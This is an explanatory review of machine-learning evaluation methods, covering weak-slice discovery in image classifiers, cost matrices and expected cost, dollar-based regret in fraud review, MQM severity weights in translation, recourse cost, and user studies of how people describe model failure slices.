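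When Chen and colleagues enlarged their bear classifier's training set by 10%, adding images chosen from weak slices raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding the same number of random images raised it to 81.7%, so more than half of the improvement came from having more data. For an object detection model, random images added only 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the chosen images.

Rarity alone is a poor predictor of which cases a model will miss. In a hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, overall sensitivity, the share of fractures that the model found, was 98.1%. Sensitivity was 91.1% for cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the cases, but 95.7% for subtrochanteric fractures, which made up only 5%, or 29 cases. The model did worst on subtle fractures, at 90.0%. These were rare and hard to see, so more examples might help only partly.

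The same paper has an example in which incorrect labels are a likely cause of poor performance. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, degenerative joint disease was the most common of three kinds of abnormality that a radiologist identified, yet the model had an AUC of only 0.76 on it, compared with 0.91 overall. The original labels had marked just 60% of those cases as abnormal. Metal hardware was the rarest of the three and had the best AUC, 0.98. Degenerative changes are also subtle, which could help explain the low AUC, so measuring the effect of the labels would require correcting them. Correcting only the test labels would show whether label errors had made the model's score misleading, while retraining on corrected labels would show whether they had also affected what the model learned.

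When several models fail on the same cases, that is the usual sign that the cases are inherently hard. Chen and colleagues interpret the 86% overlap between the weakest slices of their four object detectors this way, and they found a 73% overlap for models that locate people's limbs. But three of the four detectors were trained on the same public dataset, COCO. A gap in that dataset would make those three fail together on cases that aren't inherently hard, and wrong labels in the test set would also cause shared failures. The comparison should therefore include people and models with different training.

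Several explanations can be true at once, and slices are often related. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, adjusted for this by analysing patients' characteristics together. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Race and density had no significant association with missed abnormalities, although density did affect false alarms. Without the adjustment, the model could seem weak on a particular group only because more patients in that group had distortion.

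To keep an explanation from shifting to fit the results, *EvalRx* has its language model write down five things before the test: the suspected mechanism, a rule for selecting the slice, the expected direction of the effect, the statistical test with its minimum effect, and the quality of evidence required. For the drains, the behavioural hypothesis might be that the model treats a drain as evidence of a collapsed lung. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the false-alarm rate should then be at least ten percentage points higher for those with a drain than for those without one. If it isn't, the hypothesis has failed, however convincing the examples that inspired it. Methods that group errors by mistaken concepts, such as CB-SLICE, can supply hypotheses to test in this way.

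### How many faults do a thousand weak slices represent?

HiBug2 found 1,086 weak slices in one bear classifier, but the classifier almost certainly has fewer separate faults than that. White teddy bears, sitting teddy bears and white sitting teddy bears are three slices, but the same confusion with polar bears could cause the errors in all of them. If a fault is a set of errors that one repair would fix, counting faults requires making repairs and checking which errors each one fixes.

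Chen and colleagues tried this with white sitting teddy bears. They took 20 matching images from data kept aside for the purpose, trained the model on them for 20 more passes, and measured its accuracy again on the validation images:

| Validation images | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the repaired slice | 50.0% | 87.5% | +37.5 points |
| In overlapping slices | 84.0% | 86.2% | +2.2 points |
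| In other slices | 82.9% | 79.1% | −3.8 points |

Accuracy rose in slices that shared a property with the repaired slice, such as those containing other white objects, and the researchers conclude that weak slices are not distinct bugs. The number of slices a search returns is therefore a poor measure of how much work a model needs. The number also depends on the search settings, since allowing one more condition per slice can multiply it without changing the model.

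The experiment only weakly supports any more precise claim. It covers one repair of one model, and the gain in overlapping slices is only 2.2 points. If as few as 6% of the images in those slices also belonged to the repaired slice, their improvement alone would account for the whole gain. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with 20 random images of teddy bears, which might have helped with white sitting ones too.

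The loss elsewhere is larger than the gain in overlapping slices. Chen and colleagues attribute this loss to overfitting, meaning the model adapted too closely to the 20 new images. A developer who checked only the repaired slice would have reported a great success and released a model that had become worse at recognising other bears.

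## How is the cost of a model's errors counted?

Retraining made the bear classifier better on white sitting teddy bears and worse on unrelated slices. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much each mistake matters. Evaluators can make this judgement explicit by assigning a cost to each kind of error and adding up the costs.

### The cost matrix

A cost matrix gives the cost of each combination of true answer and model output. In this one, a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm:

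| | Output "yes" | Output "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth "yes" | 0 | 20 |
| Truth "no" | 1 | 0 |

The expected cost is the average over the N cases in the test set, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) defines it:

EC = (1/N) · Σ cost(true answer, output)

Suppose two models each judge the same 1,000 cases:

| Model | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
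| A | 30 | 20 | 95% | 30 × 20 + 20 × 1 = 620 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 93% | 10 × 20 + 60 × 1 = 260 |

Model A is more accurate than Model B, but its errors cost more than twice as much, 0.62 per case against 0.26. If a miss costs m and a false alarm costs f, B's errors cost less when 30m + 20f is greater than 10m + 60f, which simplifies to m > 2f. The exact figure of 20 hardly matters here, because any ratio of m to f above 2 gives the same ranking.

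Choosing a model by accuracy also assumes that all errors are equally costly and all correct outputs equally good. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that if every error costs 1 and every correct output costs 0, the expected cost equals the error rate, or one minus accuracy. Correct outputs can also differ in value. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) uses a matrix of utilities, which can assign a higher value to finding a tumour early than to correctly clearing a healthy patient.

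Expected cost has long been standard in speaker verification, including the evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for all classification tasks. Most machine-learning researchers use other measures. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences for *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025). Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at the two conferences outside healthcare.

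### How common the condition is, and where to set the threshold

Expected cost depends on how many cases are truly "yes". Say 100 of the 1,000 test cases were. Model A then misses 30% of the "yes" cases and raises a false alarm on 2.2% of the others, while B misses 10% and raises a false alarm on 6.7%. If only 1% of cases are "yes" in real use, 1,000 cases will bring these results:

| Model | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
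|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 22 | 82 |
| B | 1 | 66 | 86 |

Model A's errors now cost slightly less, and the break-even point has moved from 2 to 22. The evaluator can do this calculation with only the two error rates and an estimate of how common the condition will be, without a new test set.

Costs also determine when a model should raise an alarm. If a case has probability p of being "yes", not raising an alarm has an expected cost of 20p, and raising one has an expected cost of 1 − p. Raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. With equal costs, the threshold would be 50%. This rule assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, so that about 5% of the cases given a probability of 5% really are "yes". An evaluator should adjust both models' thresholds to the costs before choosing between A and B, because A might do as well as B with a lower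 threshold.

### The costliest slice may have average accuracy

A slice's contribution to the total cost is its size times its error rate times its average cost per error. The parcels from the postcode example show how this can change priorities. Suppose that 100 of the parcels without handwritten labels contain medicines, and that a wrongly read postcode costs €40 for medicines and €2 for anything else:

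| Part of the test set | Parcels | Errors | Accuracy | Cost per error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten labels | 50 | 20 | 60% | €2 | €40 |
| Other labels, medicines | 100 | 5 | 95% | €40 | €200 |
| Other labels, other goods | 850 | 25 | 97.1% | €2 | €50 |

Medicines account for 69% of the cost of errors, but a search for groups with low accuracy would miss them because the model reads their labels exactly as accurately as it reads labels overall. Reading every handwritten label correctly would save €40, which is less than the combined cost of one error on a medicine and one on any other item.

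The cost per error also depends on which kinds of errors a slice contains. The two weakest slices in the loan table had two errors each. If a lost customer costs the lender 1 unit and a bad loan costs 5, the two wrong refusals among the European men cost 2 units, and the one wrong refusal and one wrong approval among the men aged 30 to 50 cost 6.

An evaluator can search for slices where the model's errors are costly by giving a program such as SliceFinder the cost of each case in place of the model's loss. Slices found this way need even more careful checking than ordinary weak slices, because one very costly case can make a small slice look very bad.

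### Fraud review, where each error has its own price

A cost matrix assigns the same cost to every miss, but approving a fraudulent order for $2,000 is worse than approving one for $20. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, counted costs order by order in a study of fraud analysts at an online merchant. Their measure, Percent Dollar Regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought:

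PDR = [Σ over blocked genuine orders of (β + δλ) · v + Σ over approved frauds of α · v] / [Σ over all genuine orders of (1 + λ) · v]

Here v is the value of the order. The researchers set the other values after analysing data and consulting the analysts:

- A blocked customer abandons the purchase with probability β = 0.5 and leaves for good with probability δ = 0.1.
- A customer's future purchases are worth λ = 3 times the current order, so a wrongly blocked order costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value.
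- An approved fraud costs α = 3 times its value, which covers the lost item, the refund, card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

In a batch with $10,000 of genuine orders, perfect decisions would be worth $40,000. Blocking a genuine $100 order adds 0.2 percentage points to the regret and approving a fraudulent $1,000 order adds 7.5 points, although each counts as one error when accuracy is calculated.

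Three professional analysts reviewed 500 past orders in each of three conditions: with the order data alone, with the data and a model's fraud score, and with both plus an explanation of which features had most influenced the score. They could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior analyst. Passing an order on counted as a correct decision that took an extra 600 seconds.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Genuine orders blocked | Frauds caught | Regret | Average time |
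|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 18.7% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 12.0% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 81.9% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 80.9% | 12.1% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With LIME explanation | 83.2% | 8.0% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |

The score raised accuracy by about six points but hardly changed the regret. Analysts blocked fewer genuine orders, which is the cheaper error, and caught about the same share of frauds. The score also saved time, partly because analysts passed fewer orders on. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, although the explanations made no statistically significant difference to either measure. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Explanations made of random or irrelevant features led to similar decisions.

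Jesus and colleagues (2021), working with the same merchant and analysts, had reported that explanations significantly improved accuracy. The dollar measure alone can't explain the disagreement, because explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the newer study either. Amarasinghe and colleagues also used more orders, let analysts pass orders on, and used the real fraud rate of 15% instead of the earlier study's 50%. The clearest evidence that the measure matters comes from comparing decisions made with and without the score, where the same decisions show a gain in accuracy but no clear gain in money.

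That comparison used 500 orders, which may be too few to detect a moderate saving because a few large orders can dominate the regret. The analysts also worked through the conditions in a fixed sequence, from data to score to explanations, and may have improved with practice. The researchers varied the assumed costs and report that their findings held.

### Severity grades in machine translation

A translation can contain several errors, from a misplaced comma to a reversed meaning, so a simple cost matrix doesn't fit. Translation evaluators have spent more than a decade developing an alternative, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A rater marks each error in the text and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula converts these into penalty points.

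Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used weights that became influential in research:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

If a major error counts for 5 points and a minor error for 1, a passage with one major and two minor errors scores 7, which is worse than the 6 for a passage with six minor errors. If a major error counted for 3 points, the order would reverse. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart, not because it estimates harm to readers.

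They applied the scheme to translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. WMT's rankings had come from crowd workers for Chinese to English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. Freitag and colleagues employed professional translators, some of whom used MQM while others gave each passage a plain score from 0 to 6. These are some of the resulting ranks:

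| Translation | WMT | Professionals, plain score | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, second human translation | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese to English, VolcTrans | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese to English, DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| English to German, paraphrased human translation | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| English to German, Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The new rankings put human translations first, and the ranking for Chinese to English correlated negatively with WMT's. But professionals who used no severity grades produced almost the same order, so the change came mainly from the raters. If the points for major errors in the published averages are divided by five, so that an ordinary major error counts the same as a minor one, human translations still lead in both languages and no system moves by more than two places.

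The weights matter more when translations are close in quality or when a buyer needs a pass mark. Each organisation using MQM sets its own weights, as Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to the scheme, gives defaults of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a severe one. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation (2024), in *Evaluation of translation assignments*, uses 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. If the errors are of equally weighted types, four minor errors count for less than one major error under the default weights but for more under the Parliament's. In a sample of 1,500 characters, one critical error of a type with weight 1 reduces the Parliament's mark from 100 to 0.

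Raters also disagree about severity. The six Chinese-to-English raters in the study by Freitag and colleagues had similar workloads, but their average penalties ranged from 3.50 to 6.27 points. Lommel and colleagues attribute such disagreement to the nature of language rather than to failings of the raters, and advise using more than 200 sentences to get a stable score.

### Translation ratings in 2025 and 2026

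WMT now uses a simpler method for most language pairs. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used MQM for two of 16 language pairs and Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the rest. ESA raters mark errors as minor or major without categories, then give the passage a score from 0 to 100. The severity grades guide their judgement, but no formula converts the grades into the score.

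For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to show raters several translations side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive ESA* that showing three at once reduced the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and brought different raters' scores closer together. Their scale describes scores partly by the work a user would still have to do on the translation. A score of 65% to 80% means light proofreading, and 25% to 40% means a major rewrite. The 2026 ratings contain 561,481 marked errors, and *In the Blind* (2026) counts 49.1% of them as major and 50.9% as minor.

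Two grades, minor and major, may be too few for today's systems. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators grade errors in English-to-Russian translations from 1 to 5. About 27% of the errors received the middle grade. The average MQM penalty per passage is about 11.3 points if those errors count as minor and about 16.3 if they count as major.

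Changing the weights can do little to make up for errors that raters miss. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes per passage, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's raters, and found seven times as many errors. The MQM formula ranked the human translation first when applied to WMT's annotations, but third, behind two AI systems, when applied to the translators' annotations. A separate group that used nearly the same procedure as WMT's raters, but had to meet stricter language requirements, found five times as many errors as those raters did.

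### Recourse cost falls on the person judged

The costs described so far fall mostly on the model's user. A rejected applicant faces a recourse cost, which is the size of the change they would have to make to be accepted. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish this from recourse availability, which is whether any permitted change would work, and recourse options, which is the number of different ways to be accepted. The evaluator has to state which attributes may change, since an applicant may be able to earn more or pay off a credit card but can't become younger.

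In their loan example only income can change, and the model turned down 13 of the 16 applicants. The average increases needed, in the table's units, include these:

| Slice | Applicants turned down | Average recourse cost | Accuracy for all applicants in the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 5 | 47.6 | 100% |
| Women | 6 | 45.2 | 100% |
| Everyone turned down | 13 | 34.2 | 81% |
| Men | 7 | 24.9 | 67% |
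| European men | 4 | 19.5 | 50% |

The women the model turned down would need nearly twice as large an increase as the men. One woman with an income of 15 would need 95. A cost matrix that assigns costs only to errors would not include this burden, because all these refusals were correct.

The higher recourse cost for women gives the lender a reason to check whether the model requires more from women than from men with the same ability to repay, but it doesn't prove unfair treatment. None of the six women would have repaid, and a lender may have good reason to require a much higher income from someone likely to default. The averages also come from very few people. The unit also affects the comparison between women and men, since an increase of 20 is a far greater burden on someone earning 20 than on someone earning 100.

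### Costs that are disputed or unknown

Whoever pays for an evaluation usually decides how much each error costs, and their interests affect that decision. The merchant's formula counts the future purchases lost when a customer leaves, but not the embarrassment of a customer whose card is refused. People with the same job can also disagree about costs, as practitioners do about whether missing a toxic comment is worse than flagging a harmless one.

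People can choose the same model without agreeing on exactly how much worse one error is than another, if their estimates all fall on the same side of the break-even point. Suppose doctors think a miss is somewhere between 10 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With 100 "yes" cases in 1,000, model B's errors do less total harm whenever the ratio is above 2, so all the doctors would choose B. With ten such cases in 1,000, the break-even point is 22, which is within the doctors' range, so their disagreement affects the choice. They then need better evidence about the harm each error does, or a decision about whose view should count.

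Doctors may find it easier to say how likely an illness must be before they would order a test. Someone who would act at a probability of 5% is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and someone who would act only at 20% is treating it as four times as bad. Decision curve analysis, a method from medicine, compares models across such a range by their net benefit at each threshold t:

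net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t/(1 − t)

In the original test set, model A found 70 of the 100 "yes" cases and model B found 90. At a threshold of 20%, each false alarm cancels a quarter of a true positive, so A's net benefit is 0.070 − 0.020 × 0.25 = 0.065 and B's is 0.090 − 0.060 × 0.25 = 0.075. At 5%, A's is 0.069 and B's is 0.087. If the outputs stay fixed, B is better throughout the range, and the models' net benefits are equal only at 33%, where a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. In a full analysis, each model's outputs would change with the threshold.

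When neither model is better across the whole plausible range of cost ratios, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost over that range only. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, is equivalent to averaging over every possible cost ratio, including ones that no doctor would accept. Averaging over a narrower range makes sense when people are unsure of the costs. It is harder to defend when patients and a hospital are each sure of what they want but disagree, because the average may represent neither.

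### Harms without a common scale

Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, in which a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Their cost model also counts this harm for patients who are correctly treated. Giving both errors equal weight, as accuracy does, therefore treats erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death. Patients differ greatly on this, so a single weighting would conflict with many patients' own judgments. In criminal sentencing, equal weighting treats a wrongful imprisonment as being as bad as a wrongful release, a view most legal traditions reject.

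Evaluators can still compare models in such cases by reporting each harm separately. If one model makes fewer errors of every kind, nobody needs to weigh one kind against another. Otherwise, the report can state the trade-off. On the original 1,000 cases, choosing B over A finds 20 more ill people and alarms 40 more healthy ones, or two extra false alarms for each extra ill person found. Patients, doctors and regulators can judge that trade-off without first agreeing on a numerical value for either harm.

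The counts should also show who bears each harm. Suppose all 40 extra false alarms fall on people under 50, and all 20 extra cases found are in people over 70. The total cost is the same as if the errors were spread evenly, but the younger patients are harmed and only the older ones benefit.

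## Do people draw correct conclusions from the slices they are shown?

A slice from a table of loan applicants comes with a description, such as "men aged 30 to 50", but a slice of photographs often doesn't. Someone has to work out what the photographs have in common before a team can collect more data, warn users or estimate the consequences of the errors. If that person describes the wrong group, the team will work on the wrong problem. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, ran what they believed was the first study of whether slice discovery helps people describe these groups correctly.

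### Fifteen students and 180 hypotheses

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a small image model, to detect objects in everyday photographs from COCO. They studied the errors it made naturally, rather than planting any, on five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted an error when the model missed an object that was in the picture. For each kind of object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors, making 60 groups in total. Domino and PlaneSpot group images by similarity and error, while the random sets imitate a developer scrolling through mistakes in no particular order.

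Fifteen computer science students with some background in machine learning each studied 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each object, the students first looked at 40 random photographs to get a sense of the data. They then saw each slice as a grid of 20 photographs, with the model's errors outlined in red. Each student described one group on which the model did badly, selected the photographs that matched, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. This gave 180 behavioural hypotheses, three for each slice.

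To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers searched the test set for matching photographs. They used CLIP to rank the giraffe pictures by similarity to the description, looked through the 80 closest and kept up to 40 that fitted. A hypothesis counted as correct if

accuracy on typical photographs of the object − accuracy on the matching photographs > 20 points

The typical photographs were the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to a plain description such as "a photo of giraffe". The researchers found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44.

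Hypotheses based on Domino's slices were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino beat random errors at every minimum gap the researchers tried, from 10 to 40 points, while PlaneSpot did so only at 30. Slice discovery can therefore help, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices were still wrong. It's hard to say how much the random errors helped, because no students guessed without seeing any errors.

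### How the score depends on the comparison

CLIP tends to favour clear, unobstructed views. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the typical photographs but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Suppose it finds the broccoli in 60% of pictures of broccoli on pizza. That is 28 points lower than on typical photographs, so "broccoli on pizza" is a correct hypothesis if those are the baseline. If the baseline is all the broccoli photographs, the hypothesis is wrong, because the model does 2 points better on pizza.

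Johnson and colleagues preferred typical photographs as the reference because CLIP had also found the matching ones, so both samples should lean towards clear views. They repeated the analysis with all photographs of the object as the reference. They then tried a different search, for photographs that matched the student's description better than they matched the object's name. The table gives the share of correct hypotheses under each check.

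| Students saw | Typical photographs as reference | All photographs as reference | All photographs, different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino slices | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino ranked first and random errors last in all three checks. The percentages are much less certain, because the share of correct hypotheses ranges from about a third to two-thirds depending on the check.

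The study's design could also have affected the comparison between methods. Domino uses CLIP to group images, and the researchers used CLIP to search the same test set for matches. The search may therefore have returned some of the errors that Domino had already grouped, which would make its hypotheses look better. Of the 44 hypotheses left out, nine came from random errors and 35 from Domino or PlaneSpot, and nobody knows how many of those were correct. With only 15 photographs per sample, chance could also easily push a hypothesis over or under the 20-point line. If the model is right on nine of the 15, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 36% to 80%.

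The study tested students, using one model and everyday photographs. Radiologists looking at X-rays might recognise patterns that a student would miss. The instructions asked students to describe as many pictures in the slice as possible, so a student who gave a wrong description didn't necessarily believe it firmly.

### Why a clear pattern can be false

Many developers of slice discovery methods have treated coherence as evidence that a slice is useful. Domino and PlaneSpot both did well by that measure. Students matched an average of 12.9 of the 20 pictures to their description for Domino and 12.8 for PlaneSpot, compared with 8.8 for random errors. They also found the slices from both methods easier to describe than the random errors.

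But coherence did not predict correctness. The number of matching pictures was almost uncorrelated with the size of the performance gap (r = 0.08). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods. With about 85 hypotheses, a modest correlation is still possible (the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.29). Even a correlation of 0.29 would make coherence a poor substitute for checking each hypothesis.

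The reason is that a set of errors shows how common a property is among the errors, while the hypothesis is about how common errors are among images with the property. To get from one to the other, a viewer needs to know how common the property is in all the data:

error rate with the property = overall error rate × (share of errors with the property / share of all images with the property)

The model missed 24% of airplanes. Suppose 60% of the missed airplanes were far away. If 60% of all airplanes were far away, the model missed 24% of distant airplanes, the same as overall. If only 20% of all airplanes were far away, it missed 72% of the distant ones. A person looking only at the missed airplanes would see the same pictures in both cases.

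Slice discovery adds another difficulty because a program can pick out a group's failures and leave out its successes, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. A description can then fit every picture in the slice even if the model does no worse than usual on the whole group. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the methods are designed to return groups with many errors.

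In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined a group that Domino had produced with the caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". The caption made sense, but when they collected more pictures that fit it, the model failed on only 10% of them.

### Three viewers of the same slice

Three students described each of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three described the same group for only 25% of the slices, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 45%, two agreed and one differed, and for the other 30%, all three gave different descriptions.

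Even these figures rely on a lenient standard, because the researchers counted two descriptions as matching if either of two annotators thought they meant the same thing. This gave 48 matches among 120 pairs. Requiring both annotators to agree would have left only 26.

Different descriptions can still all be correct. Annotators were told to treat "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" as different groups, but a model could be weak on both. A slice can also contain more than one group. In a pilot study, where people could write anything, one description was "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The main study required a single group, so students looking at a mixed slice had to choose one and could reasonably make different choices.

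If a team gives each slice to one person, the result will therefore depend partly on who that person is. Johnson and colleagues suggest having several people describe each slice and discuss their hypotheses. The team can then test each hypothesis on more data.

### Tools that let people test their ideas

The students could not look up more pictures, though several wanted to. One wrote that it would have helped to see "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Interactive tools let users look up more pictures, but few studies of these tools have checked whether users end up with correct beliefs.

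*What Did My AI Learn?*, by Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, describes sensemaking, the process in which data scientists come to understand a model by gathering evidence, forming an explanation and revising it. The researchers used this account to design AIFinnity, a tool for analysing image-and-text models. Ten data scientists thought aloud while using it to choose an image-captioning model. The researchers concluded that the tool fitted the way participants thought and helped them discover and validate a range of model behaviours, but the participants did this validation themselves. Johnson and colleagues include the study among those that ask people to form hypotheses, but not among the few that checked whether the hypotheses were correct.

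Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (*Zeno*, 2023) interviewed 18 practitioners before building their tool. Eleven made up their own inputs to look for failures, and ten built test sets to find out how common a suspected failure was. The eight who didn't build test sets wanted to test in more detail than they did. Zeno lets people filter a dataset by any recorded or computed property and see the model's accuracy on everything that remains. Because that accuracy counts successes as well as errors, it avoids the main problem with a grid of failures.

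Four people each spent up to an hour discussing a model from their own work and testing it with Zeno. One had a model that detects which microphone a person is facing, and confirmed that it worked well at up to three metres but much worse at five. Another found that a breast cancer model did worse on images of dense tissue. The participants compared these beliefs with data, but the researchers did not check them independently. The person with the breast cancer model had also computed dozens of image properties for a single set of 6,635 images and searched them for low accuracy, which can easily turn up chance findings. A third participant wanted to see only the failures, which would have brought back the problem that Zeno avoids.

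Gao and colleagues came closer to an independent check with a tool called AdaVision. A user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool finds matching pictures in a collection of five billion and runs the model on them. The user marks each result as a pass or a failure, and the tool looks for more pictures like the failures. It also uses the early large language model GPT-3 to suggest other descriptions to try.

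Forty people with graduate-level training tested a model once with AdaVision and once with a simpler version that searched only by description. With AdaVision, 28 of them found at least one "bug", compared with 16 using the simpler version. The study counted a description as a bug if it had eight or ten failures, depending on the task. A tool that steers its search towards failures could find that many even if the model nearly always succeeds on pictures that fit the description. People therefore found more failures with AdaVision, but they may not have correctly described groups on which the model is weak.

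The researchers then ran a better test. They took 30 descriptions from AdaVision sessions, some of which one of the researchers had run, and collected 50 further pictures for each. They did the same for captions that two programs had written for Domino's groups, leaving out captions that made no sense. These are the average failure rates for two models:

| Description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
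| Plain name of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions written with BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions written with OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Measured against the plain name, AdaVision's descriptions have average gaps of 27 and 41 points, which meet the 20-point standard in the student study. The gaps for Domino's captions are only 5 to 10 points. This is consistent with the 73% for students who looked at Domino's slices, because programs wrote these captions and the models and pictures were different. The comparison suggests that people can reach correct descriptions when they can see how the model does on more pictures and change their minds. However, the averages come from selected sessions and don't show how many of the 40 users finished with a correct belief.

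The choice of tool can also influence which hypotheses people form. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026) asked 60 non-experts, each using one of three interfaces, to look for gender bias in an image captioning model. People who could mask parts of an image tested how particular visual details affected the captions. People who could filter the captions noticed broader differences in the language used for men and women. These findings concern what people noticed and how they supported their ideas, so they don't show which interface led to more correct conclusions.

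### Hypotheses written by a language model

A language model can describe the group instead of a person, but its descriptions need checking too. Some methods include a check. *LADDER* (2024) has a language model read sentences related to the images and propose attributes that an image classifier may depend on. LADDER then compares the error rate on images without each attribute with the error rate for the whole class. GH-ESD, described earlier, also tests its hypotheses against the errors.

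*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool without such a test. One language model criticises each of another model's answers, and a second step groups the criticisms into recurring issues and counts them. When GPT-4o judged answers to maths word problems from Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, the most common issue it reported was calculation errors, in 13.2% of answers. The judge had no answer key in these demonstrations.

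Twelve AI practitioners and researchers tried CLEAR and rated it, apparently on a five-point scale. Their average rating was 4.33 for usefulness in finding errors and 3.83 for trustworthiness. About three-quarters would act on the results or consider doing so, but the study did not check their conclusions against data. The student study gives reason for caution about such ratings. Students found PlaneSpot's slices easier to describe than random errors, but they were not significantly more often right about them.

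Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested language-model proposals against known weaknesses. They took questions labelled by subject or skill and counted a label as a weakness if a model got at least a third of its questions wrong. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such weaknesses, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%.

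They then tried four ways of finding these weaknesses automatically, with mixed results. The simplest, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, did best in five of seven combinations of model and questions. A method that contrasted wrong answers with right ones usually did worse. This is only weak evidence against showing successes, because the score measured recall, or how well the proposals covered the known weaknesses. It did not penalise false proposals, which would mislead a person who acts on them.

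The same paper also tested people's beliefs by asking them to predict whether a model would get a question right. Teaching them the model's failure patterns improved their predictions. Predictions are a more direct measure than usefulness ratings because the researchers can compare each one with what the model did.

### The case for showing counter-evidence

People who have formed a hypothesis tend to look for cases that support it, a habit known as confirmation bias. Language models can do the same. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested them on games in which the player must discover a hidden rule, and found that confirmation bias was one cause of failure. In failed games, the models' hypotheses often overlapped with the true rule without matching it. Such a hypothesis is hard to give up because many of the examples that fit it also fit the rule.

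Evaluation tools can make the bias worse. Johnson and colleagues point out that most of them, including AIFinnity and AdaVision, look for examples similar to ones that already support the user's hypothesis. They propose that tools show counter-evidence instead. If a student wrote "people feeding a giraffe", the tool would look for pictures of people feeding giraffes in which the model had found the giraffe. It could also show pictures in which the model had missed a giraffe with nobody nearby, since these might reveal that the model has trouble with giraffes in general.

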